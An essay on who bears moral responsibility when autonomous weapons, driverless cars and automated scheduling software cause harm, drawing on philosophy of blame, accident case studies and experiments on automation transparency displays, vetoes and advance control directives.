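The colonel read the report, so not knowing about the pipes wasn't the colonel's fault. Any blame depends on the decision to launch. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Miller (2025) denies that unpredictable weapons leave a moral gap. He argues that the people who decided to deploy a weapon are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that its effects would be unpredictable.

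This is a good reply to Matthias, but it doesn't prove that the colonel deserves blame, because taking a known risk isn't always wrong. We have to ask what else the colonel could have done. Suppose only five lorries use the road at night, and the launchers would still have been there. Waiting until dark would have cut the risk to

1 − (499/500)⁵ ≈ 0.01.

A colonel who launched by day only because it suited the staff's working hours exposed people to nearly ten times the necessary danger and deserves blame. But if the launchers were about to fire on a town, launching by day may have been the right decision. In that case, the colonel would be responsible for the decision but not guilty of wrongdoing.

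An alternative that looks safer can also be the wrong choice. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that refusing to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm may give a commander "dirty hands". If shelling the valley would have carried a 20% chance of killing civilians, the colonel could hardly justify it by saying that artillery is easier to understand than a drone.

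Tracing runs into trouble when nobody could have foreseen the harm at the earlier time either. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who at 15 deliberately makes himself more obnoxious, hoping to become popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff is needlessly rude when he lays off some of his staff, and he doesn't notice. We want to blame him, but a boy of 15 couldn't have foreseen those layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that Jeff could have foreseen at 15 that he would treat people badly, and that this is enough to blame him.

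The same reply works against the colonel, who could foresee killing innocent people by mistake, but not against the planner in Loughborough. Nothing about taking the job or learning to use the program hinted that a hospital would have to postpone operations. Somebody at the company chose to join a network in which the firms hide their schedules from one another. That person could have asked how they would learn of displaced orders, so fault is more likely to lie in the decision to join.

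We may also have to trace blame back indefinitely. If the doctor didn't realise that skipping the journal was wrong, we seem to need a still earlier fault to explain that. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that blame must ultimately rest on an occasion when someone knowingly did wrong, and that we can seldom be confident there was one. But most people probably think carelessness can be blameworthy even if the careless person never noticed it. On that view, a colonel is to blame for leaving the test report unopened even if they never thought of reading it.

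### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone of high rank, such as a president or a general, should agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The person would agree freely, knowing that the weapons were unpredictable, as a condition of holding the office. If a weapon later caused wrongful harm, the person could be punished even without any other connection to the act.

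Champagne and Tonkens compare the connection between the signer and the weapons' actions to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people agree on it. Scapegoating works the same way, but they think the signer's consent makes their arrangement fair. Anyone forced to sign would not be responsible, though whoever forced them arguably would be. The signer would also get the credit when the weapons behaved well. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse using these weapons, and suggest that if nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy them.

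The proposal has practical appeal because a general who expected punishment for the drone's mistakes would have a strong reason to ask what kinds of lorry the testers had tried.

The main objection is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. If a bank robber's friend offers to serve the sentence, the friend may go to prison, but the robber still committed the robbery. A general who has never heard of the valley can promise to resign, or to explain what happened, if a drone kills civilians there, but that promise doesn't make the general guilty of wronging the three people in the lorry. If signing for such an unreliable weapon was reckless, the general may deserve blame for signing, but tracing already covers blame for bad decisions.

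Champagne and Tonkens expect this objection. They reply that it assumes people are responsible only for acts they helped to cause or are similarly linked to, and that it might be wise to give up this assumption for automated warfare. Giving it up would provide someone to punish, but it wouldn't help the families find out whether anybody had done wrong, which Sparrow thought they were entitled to know. The other comparison Champagne and Tonkens make, with a ship's captain who accepts blame for the officers' actions, has the same weakness, because we may expect the captain to resign without believing that the captain did anything wrong.

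The agreement may also be less free than it looks. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard similarly proposed that forces should use an autonomous weapon only if some human had already accepted responsibility for its unforeseen actions. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) questions how this would work in real military institutions. An officer who will miss a promotion by refusing to sign has little freedom to refuse. The same problem could affect the contracts suggested in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), which would authorise a machine's future actions in advance.

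### Sharing responsibility

It may be a mistake to look for one person to blame. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons belongs to everyone who shapes what they do, including developers and people throughout the chain of command. Miller has a similar view, which he calls joint responsibility. His example is a strike by a drone with a human crew. A soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. In Miller's view, they are jointly responsible for killing the man, and each is also responsible for doing their own job properly.

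People who share responsibility for a harm don't divide the blame between them. If five people push a car off a cliff knowing that someone is inside, each is guilty of more than a fifth of a murder. In the same way, finding the testers at fault wouldn't reduce the colonel's blame for choosing a needlessly busy time of day.

In the valley case, the testers could have tried lorries carrying more kinds of load. The developers could have made the software ask for help when it was unsure, and the officials who bought the drone could have insisted on that feature. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* recommends considering the decision to launch a weapon together with all the decisions that led up to it. An investigator who examined all those decisions would learn more about why three people died than one who interviewed only the colonel.

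However, spreading responsibility among the testers, the developers and the colonel doesn't make any of them guilty if they all took reasonable care. In practice, when many people have contributed to a harm, each can also blame the others, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands in 1996. The UK Ministry of Defence tries to prevent this by requiring a named person for each contributing factor, such as the training data.

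Miller's account also fits some systems better than others, because it depends on people acting, or failing to act, together. A drone crew clearly acts together, but the firms in the hip-joint network mostly don't. Each runs its own plant for its own profit, and none of them planned with the others to postpone an operation. The best case for joint responsibility there is probably that they all failed to agree on a way of warning one another about displaced orders.

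### Is the gap anything new?

Several philosophers think that autonomous machines raise no special problem of responsibility. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander has enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be responsible for it. The colonel didn't choose the lorry, but could have saved the three people by keeping the drone on the ground. This control is real but very weak. A parent who sends a child to school has the same sort of control over a traffic accident on the way. It is enough to call the colonel's decision into question, but not to show that the decision was wrong.

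*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that Sparrow's imagined weapon is incoherent because it makes genuine decisions and yet can't be responsible for them. If a machine is an agent, it can be responsible, and if it isn't, its "decisions" are those of the people who built and deployed it. The colonel's drone isn't an agent. Daniel Tigard made a broader argument in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He pointed out that blame is only one of several ways we hold people responsible, and he thought these practices were flexible enough to deal with new technology.

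*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, disputes the idea that targeting mistakes involving autonomous weapon systems (AWS) must leave nobody accountable. Armed forces mostly plan to use AI in teams with people, so framing the debate as humans versus machines is inaccurate. The reply also warns against holding the wrong people responsible, which is a real danger in a team because the last person to approve a target may have contributed least to the decision.

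These arguments make it fairly clear that semi-autonomous systems haven't created a new kind of blameless harm. People died in accidents that were nobody's fault long before computers, though these systems may make such accidents more common. Sparrow accepted that some deaths in any war will have no culprit, and objected only to weapons that *typically* produce them. If everyone involved has taken care, his objection applies to the colonel's drone only if it frequently makes mistakes that are nobody's fault, and an army that knew this would be at fault for continuing to use it.

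We should also not judge commanders more harshly just because a computer was involved. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* observes that we accept some uncertainty when humans make decisions in the "fog of war", but that an official principle on responsibility for AI seems not to allow for it. If we would forgive a pilot who looked carefully and mistook the pipes for a launcher, we need a reason not to forgive the colonel. One possible reason is that the colonel could have checked the machine's judgement but chose a mission in which nobody would check it.

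### Unpredictable subordinates

Officers have always answered for soldiers whose actions they couldn't fully predict. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, uses this history to argue that autonomous weapons create no responsibility gap. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who left his post with others from his platoon and took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister.

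An American court sentenced Green to life in prison, but Schieman thinks that his leaders were also to blame. The army had waived its usual standards to enlist him. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He also listed his interests on a mental health screening form as "None other than killing Iraqis", but his unit kept him on armed duty.

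Soldiers, unlike drones, can themselves be blamed. When a soldier commits a crime against orders, we can treat the commander's failings as a separate and usually smaller matter. When a drone goes wrong, the commander may also get the blame that would have gone to a soldier.

Schieman has a good answer to this. The leaders' fault was to leave a dangerous man on duty, and they would have been just as negligent if he had never killed anyone. Their blame didn't depend on how much blame remained after the court had dealt with Green. Likewise, the colonel deserves as much blame as a bad decision to launch warrants, and the fact that the drone can't be punished doesn't increase it. If that leaves no one to blame for some of the harm, we should accept this rather than blame the colonel for it.

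The comparison is weaker when there is no warning. Green repeatedly told people what he wanted to do, but software that confuses pipes with rocket launchers may show no fault until a lorry full of pipes drives past. Soldiers also share much of their officers' common sense, so an officer who loses contact with a patrol can usually guess how it will interpret an order. Schieman recognises this difference. He compares capable machines to teenagers, whom we give less freedom than their abilities might suggest, and would restrict where and when a weapon may operate. In *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022), Jenks and Roff argue that the current theory of command responsibility will have to change because it was built around the foreseeable crimes of human subordinates.

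Sparrow complains that it is unfair to blame commanders for outcomes they could not foresee. Schieman answers, "so much the worse for fairness". That may be a reasonable attitude to the burdens of high office, but it doesn't justify blaming someone who did nothing wrong. Schieman cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita as a precedent, but it shows the danger of such blame. An American military commission sentenced Yamashita to death in 1945 for failing to control troops who had murdered civilians in the Philippines. In his dissent, US Supreme Court Justice Frank Murphy protested that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control. If Yamashita really couldn't reach his troops, punishing him couldn't teach later generals to do better, except perhaps by protecting their communications.

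### The part played by luck

Suppose ten colonels each launch a drone by day, only for convenience, in ten valleys with the same traffic. On average, about one of the drones will attack a civilian lorry. The other nine colonels behave just as badly, but nobody dies and probably nobody investigates. We tend to blame people more when things turn out badly, even though we also think they shouldn't be blamed for what they couldn't control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976.

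The ten colonels seem equally blameworthy for the risk they took. There may still be good reasons to punish only the one whose drone killed someone, such as the fact that harm is easier to prove than risk. But an army that judges its officers only by results will punish a careful colonel who was unlucky and may promote a careless one whose drone harmed no one. It would do better to review a sample of launches in which nothing went wrong.

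Williams also described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would tell the driver not to blame himself, but would think it odd if he felt no worse about the death than a passer-by did. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. A colonel who had taken every precaution might feel agent-regret about the three people in the lorry, and it would be cruel to treat that feeling as evidence that he was at fault.

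### What a blameless commander still owes

A driver like the one Williams described would normally stop, call an ambulance and tell the police what happened. He owes the family an honest account even if he owes them no apology for bad driving. Responsibility therefore includes at least two duties besides blame. One is answerability, the duty to explain what you did and why. The other is the duty to repair the harm, as when a guest who accidentally breaks a vase offers to replace it.

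Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and the duty to prevent harm. These gaps need different remedies. An army can't make someone culpable who isn't, but it can keep records that let somebody explain what happened.

The table gives a moral judgement of four commanders. The law might treat some of them differently.

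| Commander | Deserves blame? | Owes an explanation? | Who should repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel who launched by day for convenience | Yes | Yes | The state, with the colonel's help |
| Colonel who launched by day to save a town | No | Yes | The state, with the colonel's help |
| Planner in Loughborough | No | Yes, of the change of date | The firms in the network |
| Dairy operator who obeyed a false alert | A little, perhaps | Yes | The dairy |

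The colonel who was saving a town should report the strike promptly, help identify the dead, and stop other units from launching the same drone over roads used by builders' lorries. Taking these steps does not imply guilt. An army that is too quick to blame may get fewer explanations, because a colonel who expects blame has a reason to say as little as possible.

Answerability has a limit, though. The planner can explain why the joints were needed two days early, but not why the software in Poland delayed that particular hospital's order. If the firms keep no record of how their programs ranked the orders, the hospital can question everyone in the network and still not find out why.

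### Moral crumple zones

In practice, people often blame whoever was nearest when something went wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

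One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off some of the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let more water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators judged it by the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

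Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident much worse, but managers had known about trouble with the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room gave the operators false information. Elish observes that when people speak of "human error", they generally mean the operator's error, not the designer's.

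The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official French report listed several causes, including the sensors and the crew's training, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

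Elish's third main case is more difficult. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Devitt adds that Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

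The driver deserves some of the blame, because police found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone when her only job was to watch the road. But Uber had one person watch for hours while almost nothing happened, a task that decades of research had shown people do badly. It is therefore unfair to treat her looking at the phone as the whole explanation.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it applies. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the problem before the public heard of it. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident is sudden and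 highly publicised.

A 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues helps explain the difference. They asked people to assign blame for imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. So an operator's error can draw attention away from a machine's, even when the two are equally serious.

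Under the last-command rule, an inquiry would start with the operator and might well stop there. In the Austin case, the operator was the remote agent who told a driverless taxi that a school bus had no active signals. The agent may deserve some blame, depending on what the camera showed. But if Waymo dismissed the agent and changed nothing else, the next agent would have to answer the same two questions with a single "Yes" or "No".

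## What would make a commander better informed?

A better question to Waymo's agent about the school bus would have included what the car was going to do next. Designers have tried to give commanders that kind of information more systematically, with displays that show a machine's plans.

### Showing the machine's plans

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what such a display should contain. Level 1 covers what the machine is doing and what its goal is, level 2 adds the reasons for this, and level 3 adds the outcomes the machine predicts. A van's display might show that the van is heading for the depot along Mill Road (level 1) because the high street is closed (level 2), and that it will pass the school just as the children come out (level 3). A dispatcher who saw only levels 1 and 2 might well approve the route without knowing that the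 van would pass the children.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested displays of this kind on 131 students, who each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions. The better choice depended on three criteria (travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle) and on conditions along each route, such as rain. A program recommended one of the two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how the program weighted the three criteria. For the other half, they also saw which conditions the program had taken into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

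| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Bad recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Over 100 missions, a student with the fuller display would reject about four fewer good recommendations, but would still follow about seven of the 25 bad ones, as with the basic display. The screen often showed evidence of a mistake. For example, if the program had failed to account for rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. People find it hard to notice what is missing, which is also why some of Sarter and Woods's pilots took minutes to realise that a landing signal had failed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports the same pattern on a similar task, where people used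 advice faster and more accurately but were no better at rejecting bad advice.

This is a real benefit, but not quite the one a commander needs, because students improved mostly by agreeing with the program more often, which works well as long as the program is right.

Several attempts to fix this have failed. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half their students a label showing whether the program was "highly" confident in its advice (90%) or only "somewhat" confident (60%), but the label made no overall difference. Students caught 74% of the mistakes when the label read "somewhat" and 64% when it read "highly". Checking less is sensible when mistakes are rarer, but a commander will be least prepared for the mistakes a program makes when it is highly confident. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, researchers told people whose trust was misplaced to take their time and check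 the display carefully, but this didn't make them more accurate either.

Another idea is to show the information without a recommendation, so that people have to think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without recommendations, students were very slightly better at noticing faulty information (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). Reading the extra information also slowed them down. Correct decisions took an average of 17.8 seconds with it and 14.2 without. Much of that delay came from the design of the display. The most detailed display, which used simple symbols, was quicker to use than a less detailed one (15.7 seconds against 19.9), and students found it less demanding.

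Reviewers disagree about how much these displays help on average. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found a generally positive trend across 17 controlled experiments, though results varied with the task and the display. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a later meta-analysis that found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, along with more dependence on the machine. But Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and couldn't conclude that performance improves on average, though ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) notes that displays based on Chen's model sometimes increased workload and slowed decisions.

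Tests on professionals are more useful here than tests on students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret an automatic collision-avoidance system. The navigators understood the situation better when they could see more of the system's workings, and their workload didn't rise. But they took longer to grasp its decisions when the screen showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise care where time is short.

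Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. Crews seemed to benefit when displays showed what small automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, were doing, but they didn't benefit when the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own display. That is discouraging, because a commander usually delegates something more like a whole procedure.

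None of these experiments used a real system of systems, where a display may help even less. A display can show only what its own software has worked out, so the planner in Loughborough could see every detail of the local program's plan but nothing of the postponed operations. The planner might still feel better informed. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), people who were shown the goals that a software teammate had inferred felt that they worked together better, but their performance did not improve.

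### Trying the command first

The simulation tools that Siemieniuch and colleagues wanted for commanders could go beyond a display and show how other people's machines would respond. Grid operators already do something similar when they calculate the effect of losing each power line.

The planner's scheduling program could send each firm a trial version of the new date before sending the real one. The Polish firm's software might reply that another order would slip by three days, without naming the customer. The planner would then know what matters most, and the firm would have revealed very little about its schedule.

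A trial's result can go out of date within minutes. If two planners run trials for the same free slot, both will see it as free, but the second to send a real command will get a different result. Airlines deal with this by holding a seat while a customer pays. The Polish firm could likewise hold the slot for 15 minutes, so that a planner who sent the command in that time would get the forecast result. The drawback is that a printer may stand idle while a planner in Loughborough decides.

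Where chance plays a part, one trial isn't enough. Suppose a dispatcher's software simulates a van's journey n times and the van never hits anything. If the chance of a collision on each journey is p, the chance of n clean runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance of a collision on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the dispatcher can therefore be 95% confident that the chance of a collision is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, which a computer might manage overnight but probably not while the van waits at a junction.

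These figures also apply only to the simulated streets. If nobody has modelled flood water, 300,000 runs will contain no floods, and a dispatcher who reads "300,000 runs, no collisions" may be more confident than one who ran no simulation. Simulation therefore informs a commander only about things the modellers thought of. Siemieniuch and colleagues also described a shortage of tools for modelling between firms in 2015, and hoped that two European projects, COMPASS and DANSE, would fill the gap.

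### Limiting what can happen

A commander who can't predict a machine's exact behaviour may still be able to restrict it until every remaining possibility is acceptable. Suppose a pharmacy has a drone that flies at 20 metres per second for up to 30 minutes. Without limits, a fault or an odd choice of route could take it 36 kilometres away, so it might come down anywhere in an area of

π × 36² ≈ 4,070 square kilometres.

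No dispatcher can know about every playground and street festival in an area that size.

Now suppose the drone has to stay in a corridor 5 kilometres long and 200 metres wide, no higher than 120 metres, and a separate device cuts its motors if it crosses the edge. Falling from 120 metres takes

√(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds,

during which the drone could travel about another 99 metres, ignoring air resistance. The dispatcher therefore has to think about the corridor and a strip of 100 metres around it, which comes to about 2 square kilometres. Someone could walk that in an afternoon.

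| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone might come down | About 4,070 km² | About 2 km² |
| When it flies | At any time | In daylight and light wind |
| What it may do | Any delivery the software accepts | Deliveries to one clinic |
| What happens if the radio link fails | Whatever the software selects | It lands at one end of the corridor |

The choice of corridor matters more than its size. If there are 20 people outdoors per square kilometre and a falling drone strikes an area of 5 square metres, the average number of people it hits is

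20 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001.

The average is 2.5 over a festival with one person per two square metres. The dispatcher can make the command far safer by avoiding the festival, without learning anything about why drones crash.

This is probably the most dependable way to make a commander informed, because it makes the forecast easier rather than requiring more skill from the forecaster. But it depends on the limits holding. If the drone uses the same satellite receiver to find its route and the edge of the corridor, one fault can make it get both wrong. A limit on area also doesn't prevent every side effect. If the drone makes an emergency landing on the clinic's helipad, an air ambulance may have to go elsewhere. Similarly, the planner in Loughborough could ask for a rule that no change may displace a surgical order, but only the Polish firm could enforce it.

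These restrictions make the drone less useful, because it can't serve a patient who lives outside the corridor or fly on windy days. One compromise is to hand control to a person whenever the machine reaches its limits. Devitt gives the example of the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed boat that patrols the ocean automatically but switches to remote operation in situations such as avoiding a collision. The automatic part then stays within conditions it can handle, but the remote operator has to take over at the hardest moment, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened.

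### Time to say no

Sheridan's scale runs from level 1, where the person gets no help from the machine, to level 10, where the machine decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, the machine acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. Moving from level 5 to level 6 means that silence no longer stops the machine, so if the dispatcher is on the phone, the van drives on instead of waiting.

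Siemieniuch and colleagues' objection to relying on level 6 was that a veto helps only someone who is already informed. The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. With the fuller display and up to 25 seconds to decide, their students rejected 73% of bad recommendations and 9% of good ones. Suppose a dispatcher with the same rates has a veto over 100 actions, of which five are wrong. The dispatcher would stop

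0.73 × 5 ≈ 4 wrong actions and 0.09 × 95 ≈ 9 right ones.

About 70% of the vetoes would be mistakes. In practice, people would probably veto less often when wrong actions were this rare, so they would block fewer right actions but let more wrong ones through.

A veto also takes attention. If each van proposes an action every two minutes and the dispatcher needs 20 seconds to judge it, one person can properly check at most six vans, with no breaks. With ten vans, the dispatcher has only 12 seconds for each proposal. Better explanations might not help, because van de Merwe's navigators needed more time when they could see the system's reasoning. Tiredness makes the problem worse, as it did in the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues.

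Lengthening the veto period helps when the action can wait, as the hip joints can, but not when a van has to brake. In either case, the record after an accident will show that the dispatcher had a veto and didn't use it. That looks a lot like consent, even if the dispatcher was busy with nine other vans.

The objection also suggests an improvement, which is to give the veto to someone who does have the information. The planner can't judge whether another hospital's operations can wait, but that hospital can. This has a cost as well. If five organisations can each veto a change, and each independently does so 10% of the time, the change goes through only

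0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. A network in which everyone has a veto would be well informed and rather slow, so it would make sense to reserve vetoes for changes that could hurt somebody.

### Deciding in advance

Some machines act too quickly for anyone to veto their actions. Others, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, do so little for so long that nobody could keep paying attention. Devitt suggests that commanders of such machines should do their thinking beforehand and write it down in an "advance control directive".

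The commander would first work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow the simulation of a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, until they could follow each decision. For a slow system, they would speed it up so that weeks at sea passed quickly enough to hold their interest. The directive would then set out, among other things, what the machine can do, the terrain and weather it suits, its permitted missions and their limits, how much risk the commander accepts, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the machine would compare what its sensors detected with the scenarios in the directive.

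The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. These directives emerged in the 1970s, mainly to let people refuse unwanted treatment near the end of life. They carry more legal weight if the patient had good, repeated conversations with medical staff, and misleading or insufficient information can undermine them. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, who can't meaningfully agree to a machine's future actions if they've been told only some of the relevant facts.

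Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly and unpredictably, and it is extremely hard to discuss every combination of prognosis, disease and treatment in enough depth. Devitt hopes machines will be easier because people can limit what they do, and because a machine won't revise the agreement.

The first reason is good, but the second can work against the commander. A doctor who reads a directive that doesn't quite fit can ask what the patient would have wanted, whereas a machine may follow the instruction that fits most closely. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it comes across a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens and stopping to help would reveal the vessel's position. The people who wrote the directive could give an answer if they thought of this case, but otherwise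 the vessel might sail past.

Writing more scenarios helps only up to a point. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog or a lost radio link, give 1,024 combinations. A team that spent a minute on each would need about 17 hours. With 20 conditions, it would need about two years of nonstop work. General rules, such as "if the link fails, return to base whatever the weather", shorten the list. The most important rule is probably the one for situations that nobody described, and for many machines it could be to stop or withdraw.

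But the machine has to recognise such a situation first. Devitt describes a sensor that reports a truck with 95% confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs. The machine would then apply the directive's instructions about trucks, however carefully the commander had written them. The same problem would have arisen with the drone that mistook drainage pipes for a rocket launcher.

Devitt proposes the directive but reports no trial of one. Preparing it would take many hours of skilled work, which seems reasonable for a mission that an armed force or a shipping company repeats often but not for one that has to start in ten minutes. Whether it left the commander informed would depend largely on who did the rehearsing. An officer who spent a week in the simulator would know a good deal about the machine. But Devitt expects more senior officers to work from a summary of the main decisions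 and limits, and they could easily sign something they only half understood.

### Changing the job

These remedies all leave the planner in Loughborough responsible for events at a plant in Poland. Under Cherns's principles, whoever is close to the source of a problem should have the authority to deal with it. The firms could therefore give the Polish plant's manager the right to refuse a change that displaces surgery, and hold the manager responsible for the decision. The planner would then be responsible only for the change of date and for describing honestly how urgent it was. This would reduce how much the planner needs to foresee, which may be easier than improving the planner's foresight.

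Cherns also advised designers to specify only what they must. Siemieniuch and colleagues apply this to contracts between firms, which should leave people room to work around unexpected problems. They add that this needs care because the same contracts settle who is liable. Two of the other principles also conflict, because Cherns wanted flexible roles but clear boundaries between parts of an organisation. A sensible compromise for the hip joints would be to specify who must call whom when an order is running late, and let those people work out the solution. Siemieniuch and colleagues argue for the principles but don't report testing them on a real network.

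Sharing information between owners is the most direct solution. After the 2011 blackout, FERC and NERC recommended that grid operators get more real-time data about their neighbours' equipment. Manufacturers risk more by sharing, since a rival could use a firm's schedule to work out how busy it is and what to charge. If every pair of firms needs its own agreement, the paperwork also grows quickly, from 10 agreements for 5 firms to 190 for 20. With a shared hub, 20 firms would need only 20 agreements, but they would all have to trust whoever ran it.

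More data makes a commander better informed only if somebody's job includes looking at it, as Imperial's unwatched screen showed. Siemieniuch and colleagues suggest that networks should also test themselves for faults automatically, as some equipment already does, but they expect this to work mainly for technical faults. A self-test probably wouldn't have caught the confusion over "ready on Friday", because that message arrived correctly.

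Decision logs can inform later commands, though not the ones they record, if somebody studies them. Devitt suggests making that easier by condensing uneventful hours and drawing attention to changes and surprises. A useful log would record what was on the commander's screen and how long the commander had to decide, because readers can't tell from "approved, 14:32" alone how well informed the commander was.

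Training before the first command can help. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a simulated ship using a program that recommended which way to turn and was right 87.5% of the time. Before starting, the students learned what the program took into account, including the rule that a ship giving way should pass behind the other. They followed its advice more closely and steered more safely than students in an earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the program to take this rule into account, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation. In a second experiment, showing some students the program's confidence in each recommendation didn't help.

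Training can also include a simulator test of whether a dispatcher is informed or only feels informed. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), which compares ways of introducing people to an AI partner, includes a questionnaire about what the partner would do in particular situations. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), researchers paused a simulation five times to ask people supervising two robot vehicles what was happening and what would happen next. A dispatcher could take a similar test, lasting about an hour, every few months. The employer could use the wrong answers to decide what to teach or which journeys to rule out.

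The simplest useful change for the planner may be a line on the screen reading, "This change will delay another customer's surgical order by three days." The planner could keep the original date or ask the Polish manager to find out whether the other hospital can wait. That call might take most of a morning, and someone at the other hospital would have to decide which patients' surgeries to postpone.
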